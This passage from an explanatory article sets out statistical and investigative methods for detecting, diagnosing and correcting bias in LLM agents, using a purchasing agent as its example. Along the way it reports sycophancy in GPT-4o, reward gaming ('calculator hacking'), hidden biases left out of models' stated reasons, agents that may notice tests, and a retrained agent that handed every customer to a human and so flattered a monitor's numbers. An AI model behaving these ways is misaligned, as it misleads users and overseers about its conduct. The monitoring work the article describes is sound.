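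*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes this problem with an agent that designed neural networks. The agent kept proposing changes close to its most recent success and never tried several other directions listed in its instructions. The paper attributes this mostly to the workflow, which tested one change at a time against the best design so far. It offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, because the same model was not run under a different workflow.

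In a paired probe, the tester gives the agent two inputs that differ in only one feature and checks whether the answer changes. The purchasing company could run each of 200 past orders twice in a test environment, once with A listed first and once with B listed first, keeping everything else the same.

### Counting the flips

Here is one possible result:

| | B listed first: proposes A | B listed first: proposes B | Total |
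|---|---|---|---|
| A listed first: proposes A | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| A listed first: proposes B | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 98 | 102 | 200 |

In 150 pairs, the agent chose the same supplier both times. In the other 50, its choice changed. It chose whichever supplier came first in 36 of those pairs and whichever came second in 14.

Some flips would occur even if the order of the list made no difference, because the agent can give different answers to the same input. But those flips should go in each direction about equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the 50 flips are from an even split:

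z = (36 − 14) / √(36 + 14) = 3.11

The p-value is about 0.002, so the position on the list almost certainly matters. If the company had treated the 120 and the 98 as results from unrelated sets of orders, the p-value would have been about 0.03. Pairing gives a clearer answer because it removes the variation between orders.

The test uses only the flipped pairs, but the size of the effect depends on all the pairs. Moving A from second place to first raises its share by 22/200, or 11 percentage points. Adding another 1,350 pairs with no flips would leave the p-value the same but reduce the effect to only 1.4 points.

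When few pairs flip, the choice of test version can determine whether the result is significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a transplant. Eight children changed, seven of them for the worse. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact version gives 0.070. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives 0.039. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. The exact version's rate averaged only 2%, so that version misses more real effects.

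#### How much the agent varies by itself

A different outcome in a single pair is weak evidence of bias. In the hospital-bed simulation described earlier, Arslan counted every pair of patients with different outcomes as biased. Some of those differences could have been ordinary variation between runs, and running identical patients through the simulation twice would have shown how many.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) repeated identical inputs and found a mistake in their own earlier draft. They had given models the same job, loan and medical cases under six kinds of name, which suggested different combinations of race and gender, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each case. On average, this gap was about 2.4 times the gap between two runs of the same input, which they took as substantial disparity. But even if the scores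 vary only at random, the range of six is wider on average than the difference between two. If the scores are normally distributed, it is 2.25 times as wide, so nearly all of the apparent disparity could have been noise.

The corrected analysis compares one six-way range with another. It found a small effect in four of the hiring tests, where names that suggested white men got the lowest scores. The effect was at most about a third of the standard deviation between repeated runs.

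#### Changing several features in one experiment

Testing features one at a time takes many test orders, so a company that suspects several features can vary them together. Allouah and colleagues did this in their mock shop and used a regression to estimate the separate effects of position, price, rating and tags. For one agent, an "Overall Pick" tag multiplied the odds of a product being chosen by about nine. When the agent was told to ignore position and prioritise price, the tag multiplied the odds by only 1.3. The purchasing company could randomise list order, description length and supplier names in the same set of test orders.

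### Searching for features nobody suspected

The company tested the list order because somebody thought of it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a pipeline that looks for influential features automatically. They were interested in hidden ones, which change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. The pipeline works as follows:

1. **Group the inputs.** An algorithm sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten clusters by meaning. The researchers take three from each.
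2. **Suggest features.** A language model reads those 30 inputs and lists features that might sway a decision. For each, it describes one edit that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or removes it. It doesn't see the tested model's answers, so it can't choose features that happen to match them.
3. **Write the pairs.** A second model makes both edits to each input. A third checks a sample of the pairs and drops the feature if fewer than 75% of them are clean.
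4. **Remove features the model openly uses.** If the tested model cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the unedited inputs, the pipeline drops it.
5. **Test in stages.** The first stage has 200 pairs, and later stages add more. After each stage, McNemar's test compares the flips in the two directions, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.
6. **Check the reasoning again.** The pipeline also drops a feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of its answers to the pairs that flipped.

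Because repeated testing raises the false alarm rate, the pipeline uses a much stricter significance threshold in the early stages. For a single feature tested at the 5% level, testing could stop halfway through only if the p-value were below about 0.006. The pipeline also abandons a feature that has less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Together, these rules saved about a third of the calls to the tested models.

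#### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 inputs), approve loans (2,500) and admit students to a university (1,500).

The pipeline reported 52 hidden biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the application gave a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

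Earlier researchers had already found effects of gender and race by hand. The pipeline found these again, and every one of them favoured women or the minority group. It also found some effects that the earlier work on the hiring data hadn't covered:

- QwQ-32B chose applicants for interview 4.0 points more often when their CVs mentioned Spanish, though the job didn't ask for it.
- Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more loans when the application was in fluent English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points.
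- The two Gemma models also preferred a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

The paper uses "bias" in a purely descriptive sense. The pipeline can't distinguish a preference that a lender might defend, such as one for clearly written applications, from one that a lender would struggle to defend, such as one based on religion.

The pipeline removes any feature that a model openly discusses, so the list also doesn't rank what influences the models most. Good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points in one test, but the model cited it 79% of the time, so it didn't count as hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden biases in admissions, largely because it discussed applicants' backgrounds so openly. The purchasing company should skip these filters, because it would want to know about an 11-point effect of list order whether or not the agent mentioned it.

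#### A problem with the confidence intervals

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of religion runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, which only just excludes zero, yet the p-value is less than one in a million. Of the 52 biases, 17 have intervals that include zero, even though each passed a strict significance test.

The likely reason is that the researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, while McNemar's test uses the pairing. Based on the p-value, a paired interval would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points. In simulations reported in *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, ignoring the pairing made intervals up to 17% wider. Here it more than doubled the width, presumably because the two versions of each application are nearly identical.

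So the existence of the religion effect is better supported than its interval suggests, but the estimated sizes of the effects deserve more caution. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effects as lower bounds because strict tests miss borderline biases. That is a good reason to think their list of biases is incomplete, but the listed effects are more likely overestimated than underestimated. With typical sample sizes, the pipeline could reliably detect effects of about 4 to 5 points. A smaller effect usually needed favorable chance variation to pass the tests, and that variation also inflates its estimate.

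When the researchers generated new pairs for nine features with three different random seeds, every effect kept the same direction. The sizes were less stable, and one gender effect was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points across the three seeds.

### When the pairs are misleading

Changing only one thing between paired inputs is hard. The check in step 3 removed 235 of 556 candidate features, or 42%. To test for a preference for long CVs, for example, the editing model added achievements to one version and deleted them from the other, so preferring the longer CV would have been reasonable. To test school prestige, it replaced Harvard with a community college, which often turned a bachelor's degree into a shorter associate degree.

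Even a clean edit can carry more than one meaning. Morla and colleagues point out that a name that suggests a person's race may also suggest social class, or be more or less familiar. The Spanish result is similarly ambiguous. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated that test with French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish had the largest effect in three of the models, while French and German had little effect. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models may be responding partly to ethnicity rather than language skills, but each test had only 200 pairs and none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction.

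#### Invented inputs

Testers often choose cases where the decision is close, since these are the easiest to flip. The case files in *MIRAGE* (2026), a test for anti-Muslim bias, are deliberately ambiguous, so that an unbiased agent could plausibly decide either way. This makes a bias easier to find but exaggerates its effect in ordinary use. Suppose swapping the supplier names moves A's share by 20 points on close orders and has no effect on the rest. If one order in ten is close, the overall effect is two points.

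Invented cases can also leave out details that matter. Morla and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions against bias worked in simplified hiring tests but stopped working once the tests included realistic context. The purchasing company can avoid much of this problem by editing a random sample of orders from its log.

#### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that sees the same order twice with the suppliers swapped may realise that someone is checking its consistency. Morla and colleagues made a separate call for every version of a case, so the model never saw the versions together. The company should also use separate calls, with the same prompt and tools as in production. These steps won't help if the agent notices some other sign of a test, such as a delivery address that doesn't exist.

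#### Single decisions and long tasks

Most of these experiments test one decision at a time. Even the more "agentic" conditions in *AgentFairBench* are single calls to a model. In one, the model can ask for more information but never receives any. A real agent might search, compare options, ask a colleague and revise its choice, and each step could strengthen or weaken a bias.

The evidence on what happens to bias over several steps is mixed. Arslan's group of nine agents was biased about as often as his single agent. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026) reports a test of racial bias in medical decisions. Putting DeepSeek V3 inside an agentic workflow reduced the average difference between groups from 0.26 to 0.16, but the share of tests that detected a bias rose from zero to 1.7%. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment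 that exposed some agents in a group to a gender bias. The exposure hardly affected the predictions of groups that used GPT-5.4 and had the largest effect on groups that used Gemini 3. A step that arbitrated between predictions sharply reduced the effect when only one agent had the bias.

A tester can put a paired probe in the middle of a long task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) did this with agents that carry out multi-stage analyses. At 40 points in the work, it changed the data so that the right decision was to go ahead in one version and to hold back in the other. The agents were right 92% of the time when they should have gone ahead, but only 19% of the time when they should have held back. Testing only the first kind of case would have made the agents' judgment look excellent.

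The purchasing company could save a session just after the agent has finished its searches, change one detail and let the agent continue. It should also run some pairs from the beginning, because a test that starts after the searches will miss any bias in what the agent searches for.

### Planting a bias to test the monitor

If a monitor has never raised an alarm, the agent may be unbiased, or the monitor may not work. The company can find out which by planting a known bias and checking whether the monitor detects it.

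The easiest way to test the CUSUM is to alter a copy of the log. Starting from a period in which A got 50% of the orders, the company could randomly change one in ten of the proposals for B into proposals for A, which raises A's share to 55%. The CUSUM with a threshold of 6.7 should then raise an alarm after about six weeks of orders on average. The company can repeat this with different random changes to measure how often the alarm comes within, say, ten weeks. If the average delay is much longer than six weeks, something is wrong with the calculations or the assumptions behind them.

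An altered log tests only the statistics. To test the rest of the process, including the probes and the investigators, the company needs a copy of the agent that has the bias but can't place real orders.

#### Biases planted by instruction

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their pipeline by giving Gemma 3 27B secret instructions, for example to approve every applicant with a certain feature and never mention it. They instructed biases for and against each of 20 features, 40 in total. The pipeline found 34 of these secret biases and identified the direction correctly each time. It missed the other six because the model that checks the reasoning wrongly labeled Gemma's reasoning as citing the feature. The pipeline correctly excluded all 40 biases when Gemma was told to state them openly.

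With 40 trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The rate was also measured on very strong biases. An instruction to *always* approve certain applicants should have a much larger effect than the 3 or 4 points that the pipeline found in ordinary models, so the pipeline would probably miss far more of these smaller biases.

#### Biases planted by training

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted biases through training instead. They trained copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases:

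- diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman
- recommending aggressive treatment when the patient is young
- choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian

They kept the 163 copies that showed the bias often enough with the relevant patients and rarely enough with others. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then audited each copy three times. Gemma started each audit with ten of the copy's answers, three of which showed the bias, and could write its own medical cases to test for possible biases. A judge scored Gemma's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

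The researchers made sure that the biased answers were about as accurate as the others. Otherwise, the auditor could have found the bias just by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. That method wouldn't work on the purchasing agent, because its proposals for A are all acceptable.

The auditor found the racial bias easiest to identify and the age bias hardest. The likely reason is that the copies often gave the racial bias away. The table shows how often their reasoning cited the patient's characteristic when they gave the biased answer, and how many of its 15 turns the auditor used when it had no tools for looking inside the model:

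| Planted bias | Copies audited | Reasoning cites it | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 79% | 3.1 |
| Gender | 59 | 44% | 3.3 |
| Age | 43 | 9% | 4.1 |

The auditor used only 3.4 turns on average, although its instructions encouraged it to use most or all of the turns available. It made slightly more effort on the age bias but still stopped long before it had to. A company that uses a model as an investigator should probably require a minimum number of tests and check whether the investigator varied every feature on a list.

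Extra information sometimes made the audit worse. In one case, a technique meant to make the model more honest caused it to mention lithium, a drug that wasn't in the patient's notes. The auditor spent one of its three audits pursuing a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and didn't test the patient's age in any of them.

Wang and colleagues report how well the auditor described each bias, not the share of biases it found or how long a monitor would take to detect one in live use. All 163 copies had a bias, so the scores can't show how often the auditor would report a bias in an unbiased model.

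Training can also change the copies' behaviour in other ways. When Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the training, the share of the copies' reasoning that used bullet lists rose from 2.4% to 11.1% on a set of maths problems. A monitor might detect that change in style and be wrongly credited with finding the bias. Wang and colleagues found that blending a trained copy with the original model could reduce such side effects, often without weakening the bias much.

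#### A test for the purchasing company

The company could prepare 20 test copies that favour A to different degrees and from different causes, plus some unbiased copies. The people who run the monitor shouldn't know which copies are biased. Before the test, the company should decide what counts as finding a bias, such as naming both the favoured supplier and the feature responsible. It can report the detection rate and delay for each degree of bias, and the false alarm rate on the unbiased copies.

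Twenty copies are too few to measure the monitor's detection rate precisely. If it finds 17, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. But the three misses may be more useful than the rate. If they all involve the agent's search queries, the company knows it has failed to record those queries.

### When probes and live proposals disagree

The agent's choices in the unedited half of a probe should resemble its choices in live use. In the purchasing example, the live catalogue lists A first, and A gets 60% of orders both in live use and in the test with A first. If A had got only 45% in that test, the company should have suspected a problem with the test before trusting its results. The sample of orders might have been unusual, a tool might have been missing, or the agent might behave differently when tested.

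Averaged over both list orders, A's share in the test was 54.5%, so if the company randomised the order of its live catalogue, A's share should fall from 60% to about 55%. If it stayed at 60%, that would suggest the test had exaggerated the effect of position. The 4.5 points above an even split could come from chance or from something the test held fixed, such as A's longer descriptions.

When the live proposals show a clear lean but the probes find nothing, the agent may still be biased. The company may have tested the wrong feature or too few pairs, or the bias may arise earlier in the session than the point where the probes begin. The lean may instead have come from a mix shift.

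A probe can also find a strong effect when the live total looks normal. Two effects may cancel out, as they did for the northern and southern branches, or the feature may be rare. Suppose the agent favours A by 20 percentage points on orders for laboratory equipment, which make up 5% of the total. A's overall share rises by one point, or two orders a week, and the company would need nearly two years of orders to detect that reliably. The laboratory would still get A for 70% of its orders, and a few hundred paired probes on those orders could reveal the cause in an afternoon.

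## From alarm to cause and correction

An alarm means only that the counts have moved further from the baseline than they usually would by chance. The cause could be the agent's model, its prompt, a tool, the incoming orders, the judge or a fault in the log, and each needs a different repair. If the cause were a broken catalogue search, the company would waste money by retraining the model and might teach it to work around the fault.

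### An order of investigation

The purchasing company can save work by starting with the cheap checks, since these sometimes settle the matter within an hour:

1. **Check the data and the judge.** Look for missing or duplicated rows. If an LLM judge labels the feature, have it re-score the anchors.
2. **Check for a mix shift.** Standardize the shares to the usual mix of orders.
3. **Find the slices that carry the change.** Compare A's share before and after, by branch, order type and user.
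4. **Compare versions.** List every change to the model, prompt, tools and catalogue around the time the drift began, and rerun the same orders under the old and new versions.
5. **Probe.** Use paired inputs to test the features that the earlier steps point to.
6. **Act**, then use new proposals to check that the correction worked.

Correction should sometimes come before diagnosis. An employer whose agent may be turning away qualified applicants should suspend it at the first credible sign and investigate afterwards. But the employer should save the prompt, tool settings and logs before changing anything, because a hurried fix can destroy evidence of the cause.

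The first step depends on recent human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people relabel about 300 items a week, with extra weight on newer catalogue items, where drift is most likely. If the judge has drifted, the team re-tunes its rubric. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one in case it needs to revert.

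For the third step, suppose A's share has risen from 50% to 60%, or 20 extra orders a week. If A's orders rose from 50 to 68 out of 100 in the north and from 50 to 52 out of 100 in the south, the north accounts for 18 of the 20. The company can then look for what changed there. It should also check whether the pattern holds in the following week's orders, in case it arose by chance.

#### Rerunning the same tasks

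Rerunning old orders keeps the mix of tasks fixed, so a change in the mix can't explain any difference between versions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. The method would have revealed "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, in GPT-5.1 before its release.

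Replaying old conversations doesn't always give accurate rates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the rate in live use was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and live environments, such as tools that behaved differently, and much less from the use of old conversations. The purchasing company should therefore replay its orders with the search results and prices that the agent saw at the time.

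It should also test changes in combination. Suppose it updated both the model and the search tool in the same week, and then reran 400 old orders under each combination:

| | Old search tool | New search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A gets 50% | A gets 50% |
| New model | A gets 50% | A gets 60% |

In this version of the example, the new model tends to pick the first supplier listed, and the new tool lists suppliers alphabetically, while the old one shuffled them. The lean appears only when both updates are in place, so testing either one alone would not have revealed it.

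In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a similar procedure for a customer-service agent at the delivery company Meituan. When they confirm a failure, they replay it where they can, varying the model, the written policy and the tools independently. A policy change at about the same time as the failure isn't enough evidence that the policy caused it. They use only the failures they trace to the model as training data and send the rest to whoever maintains the faulty part. If they can't isolate a cause, they record several causes or "unknown".

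The same logic applies within a session. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund it should have refused. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision made in the previous step, so the developer should change that one and see whether the outcome changes. Having a language model read the transcript is a poor substitute. On one benchmark, the best attribution method identified the right step only about 14% of the time. To explain a lean, the company would need to replay many sessions, because any one of them might have ended with A anyway.

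### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows a real bias through most of these steps. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, ChatGPT's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, staff began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

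OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, which is understandable because a tiny rate can rise by a large percentage and still be tiny. If one response in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, a 175% rise would mean 2.75 in 10,000, and almost any reader would still see nothing odd.

With GPT-5.4 the increase was much larger, and this time the slices gave the first clue. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT:

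(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

According to Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*, mentions of goblins in responses from the "Nerdy" personality rose by 3,881.4% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737.3% in "Quirky" and 452.9% in "Cynical", while "Professional" and "Efficient" changed little or fell slightly. If the word had simply become fashionable online, mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities. The Nerdy prompt, which told the model to use language playfully, partly explained the pattern, but unless that prompt had changed, it couldn't explain why mentions kept rising across models.

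#### The reward behind the habit

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

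Chance is an unlikely explanation. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 leaning toward the creatures. If the reward had no bias either way and the datasets were independent, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

The comparison is less conclusive than a paired probe, though, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that. Replacing each goblin with a plainer image and scoring the answer again would have separated the two explanations. The distinction matters for the repair because a reward that favours whimsy in general could produce a new tic after someone removes the old one. There are some hints of this in the GPT-5.5 data, where OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

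#### A habit that outlasted its source

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But during training, mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, so the habit had probably transferred. OpenAI describes how reusing the model's answers as training data can strengthen such a habit. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. The company then uses some of the model's answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

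OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had outside that setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress goblin mentions.

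Christoph Riedl, a professor at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies commit a data centre to training for months and have little influence once it starts. A company that investigates slowly can therefore train another model before it finds the cause. If staff had looked for the cause in November, they might have found it before GPT-5.5 began training, although the pattern was much weaker then.

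They checked the word only because a researcher happened to notice it. Nobody listing features to monitor would have thought of goblins. A program that compared the frequency of every word between two versions might well have caught the rise, but it would also have listed many harmless changes, and someone would still have had to decide that this one deserved attention.

#### What a harmless case can show

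The goblins are good evidence that a habit can begin in a small slice, look harmless in every response and spread beyond the setting that produced it. They are weaker evidence about how easily a company would find a consequential bias. A computer can count the word "goblin" exactly, and the word hardly ever belongs in an answer about software, whereas Supplier A's name belongs in half of the purchasing agent's proposals, so its appearance in one doesn't by itself indicate bias. People also mention goblins to each other because they are funny, but have little reason to mention an ordinary order for office chairs.

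OpenAI could also inspect the rewards and the training data. A company that uses a provider's model can't, and may be able to establish only that the new version shows a behavior the old one didn't. Also, nobody had a financial reason to defend the goblins, whereas supplier A would have one to defend its share of the orders.

Riedl thinks the next such habit could be dangerous. The worry is reasonable, given that the training process failed to stop the goblin habit, but people can't tell from one bias they found how many others they missed.

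### Standard checks that looked good

OpenAI had missed a more serious change a year earlier, which it described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

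Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the other results. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together made the model more sycophantic.

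This case shows the risk of relying only on aggregate data. OpenAI's aggregate data measured whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model does well on that measure. The testers who talked to the model came closer to identifying the problem, because flattery is visible within a single conversation, unlike a preference between two acceptable suppliers. OpenAI could have used the testers' unease to decide what to count, such as how often the model agreed with a user who was wrong.

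Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026:

- Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, to reduce delays.
- A bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour.
- A new instruction told the agent to keep its text short.

Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a general decline. At first, neither the evaluations nor Anthropic's own use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

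Weeks of testing had shown no sign that the instruction did harm. Engineers found the damage by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to test every change to this prompt that way, and to have more staff use the same version as the public. Declining quality isn't the same as a lean toward one option, but the purchasing company could face a similar difficulty. If three small changes overlap, the shift in the overall figure may not match the start date of any of them. Separating the sessions by version would make the effect of each change easier to see.

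### When a tool causes the lean

*Debugging multi-agent AI*, a post by a developer at Sentry, which sells software-monitoring tools, describes a system of three agents that analysed technical questions, such as whether to rewrite a program in another language. The Advocate argued for the proposal, the Skeptic argued against it, and the Synthesizer read both briefs and wrote a balanced analysis.

The analyses kept favoring one side. The developer read the tool outputs and found that the Advocate's web searches each returned three or four solid pieces of evidence, while the Skeptic's search terms matched the available data poorly and returned only one generic result. The Synthesizer reasonably gave more weight to the better-sourced brief, so retraining it or instructing it to be more balanced would have been the wrong fix.

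The developer says the system argued against ideas that deserved support, but a weak brief from the Skeptic should have made the system more likely to support them. Rerunning the same questions with equally good search results for both sides would test the explanation.

The fault can also lie in how a model uses a working tool. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, staff noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results. They corrected this by improving the tool's description, without changing the model, as Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* explains. Similarly, if the purchasing agent habitually searched for "office supplies next-day delivery", it would see more of A's products, and the company would have to count its search terms to find out why A was ahead.

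### Choosing a correction

A company can often apply a quick correction first and a more thorough one later:

| Correction | Typical speed | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Minutes | A fault in the prompt, or a stopgap | The agent ignores it, or other work suffers |
| Shuffled options | Days | A preference for a position on the list | The agent still chooses by position |
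| Rollback | A day or so | A recent update | The company also loses the update's benefits |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | A habit in the model | New side effects |
| Suspension | Minutes | Serious or irreversible harm | People may have the same bias |

OpenAI combined two of these for GPT-4o. It changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, a step it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

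Instructions are easy to try, but they fail too often for anyone to assume they worked. Allouah and colleagues failed to remove a position bias with an instruction. The bias persisted even when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so the page layout wasn't the cause. The researchers conclude that the remedy probably has to come from the system's design. Instructions can also cause new problems, as Anthropic's request for shorter text did.

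Shuffling the options addresses the suppliers' complaint better than the buyer's. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials. Showing each product first equally often removes the effect of position from the totals. But Buecheler and colleagues warn that a 50% share for each product doesn't mean the agent is indifferent between them, since an agent that always picks the first product would produce the same share. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the first product about 97% of the time.

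Shuffling the list would give A and B equal chances of coming first, but the purchasing company might still pay $412 instead of $405 because A came first. The company could instead ask the agent twice, reversing the list the second time, and use a rule such as choosing the lowest price whenever the two answers differ. In the earlier probe, the rule would have decided 50 of the 200 orders. This method doubles the number of calls to the agent, which is probably affordable for purchases of this size.

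Rolling back to an earlier version makes sense even before anyone understands the fault, provided that version still exists and didn't have the same bias. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes engineers reversing a change for Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the suspected bug on that model.

Retraining can remove a habit from the model itself, but the result depends heavily on the training method. Over five rounds, Jiang and colleagues reduced the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure from 6.42% to 1.97%. They trained the model on its own replies at the point of each mistake, with guidance from a copy of the model that was given the diagnosis and the repair. When they instead used preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the repaired reply to the original, the agent learned to hand customers over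 to a human immediately. It passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the method they adopted. An agent that hands everything over makes very few bad decisions, so a monitor that counted only bad decisions might have shown a large improvement.

Suspension can be partial. If the agent's proposals are skewed only for the northern branch, managers there could choose suppliers themselves while the agent continues to serve the south.

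#### When the number recovers and the cause remains

The crudest way to fix A's share would be to move 20 of its 120 orders at random to B each week. A's share would then be exactly 50%, but some urgent orders would go to the slower supplier, and the agent would still favour A.

Engineers can unintentionally leave a cause in place when a workaround hides it. In December 2024, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next word when running on one type of chip, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. A fast method for finding the most probable words sometimes gave completely wrong results.

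Similarly, retiring the Nerdy personality improved the figures at once because that setting accounted for two thirds of the mentions, but the habit was already in the data for the next model.

Sometimes the number recovers even though the correction had no effect. Suppose A's true share is 55%, and the control chart raises an alarm after a week in which A happens to get 122 orders. The expected number for the following week is 110, even if the company changes nothing. A manager who had just rewritten the prompt might mistakenly attribute most of the improvement to the rewrite.

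The company should therefore measure the suspected cause as well as the share. If list order was responsible, a new set of paired probes should show about as many flips toward the first supplier as toward the second. The company should also run the monitor on enough new orders to detect the old lean, which takes about a week for a lean of ten points and about a month for a lean of five.

### Approved proposals as training data

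Training the next agent on proposals that managers approved can preserve or increase a bias, even though these proposals look like examples of good work. If 60% of the proposals favour A and managers approve everything, a model that imitates the record will also favour A about 60% of the time. That share will grow if managers approve proposals favouring A even slightly more often than the others.

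Suppose managers approve 95% of the proposals for A and 90% of those for B, perhaps because A is the more familiar name. Each round of training multiplies the odds of A by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A's share rises from 60% to 61.3% after one round and 72% after ten. An agent that started unbiased, at 50%, would reach 63% after ten rounds. The share never moves much more than a point in one round, so comparing each version with the previous one would be a poor way to detect the drift.

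Filtering is harder here than it was for goblins, because OpenAI could search for creature words, whereas no individual order to A is wrong. The company could balance the suppliers by giving each of 80 approved orders for B 1.5 times the weight of each of 120 for A. But if A usually came first on the list, the model might still learn to choose whichever supplier comes first. Shuffling the list within each training example would remove the link between position and choice.

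Jiang and colleagues take several precautions to keep a model from training on its own mistakes. A different model, from an outside provider, finds the failures and writes the repairs, and an independent check must accept each repair before it becomes training data. They keep training cases separate from evaluation cases, and a person approves each release. The purchasing company could add a sample of orders that managers decided without seeing the agent's proposal. It should also count A's share in the training data before every round, which takes a few minutes and might prevent months of drift.

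### Who should own the alarm

If an alarm goes to a shared inbox, everyone may assume that somebody else is dealing with it. One named person should be responsible for each alarm until the company finds the cause or records a reason for closing it. The search team would still fix the search tool and the provider would still fix the model, but the person responsible for the alarm needs a list of recent changes from each of them.

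Anthropic lacked such a list in August 2025. A bug was sending some requests to the wrong servers, at first about 0.8% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped that day, but staff had no clear way to link them to recent changes and did not immediately make the connection.

The owner also needs the authority to suspend the agent, and preferably shouldn't be the person whose targets depend on keeping it running. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its test results were good but a few testers had doubts. OpenAI launched the update and later called that decision wrong. It has since committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence alone if necessary. The purchasing company could decide in advance how large a bias, or how serious a harm, would trigger a suspension, because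 the decision will be harder once people rely on the agent.

### Decisions already made

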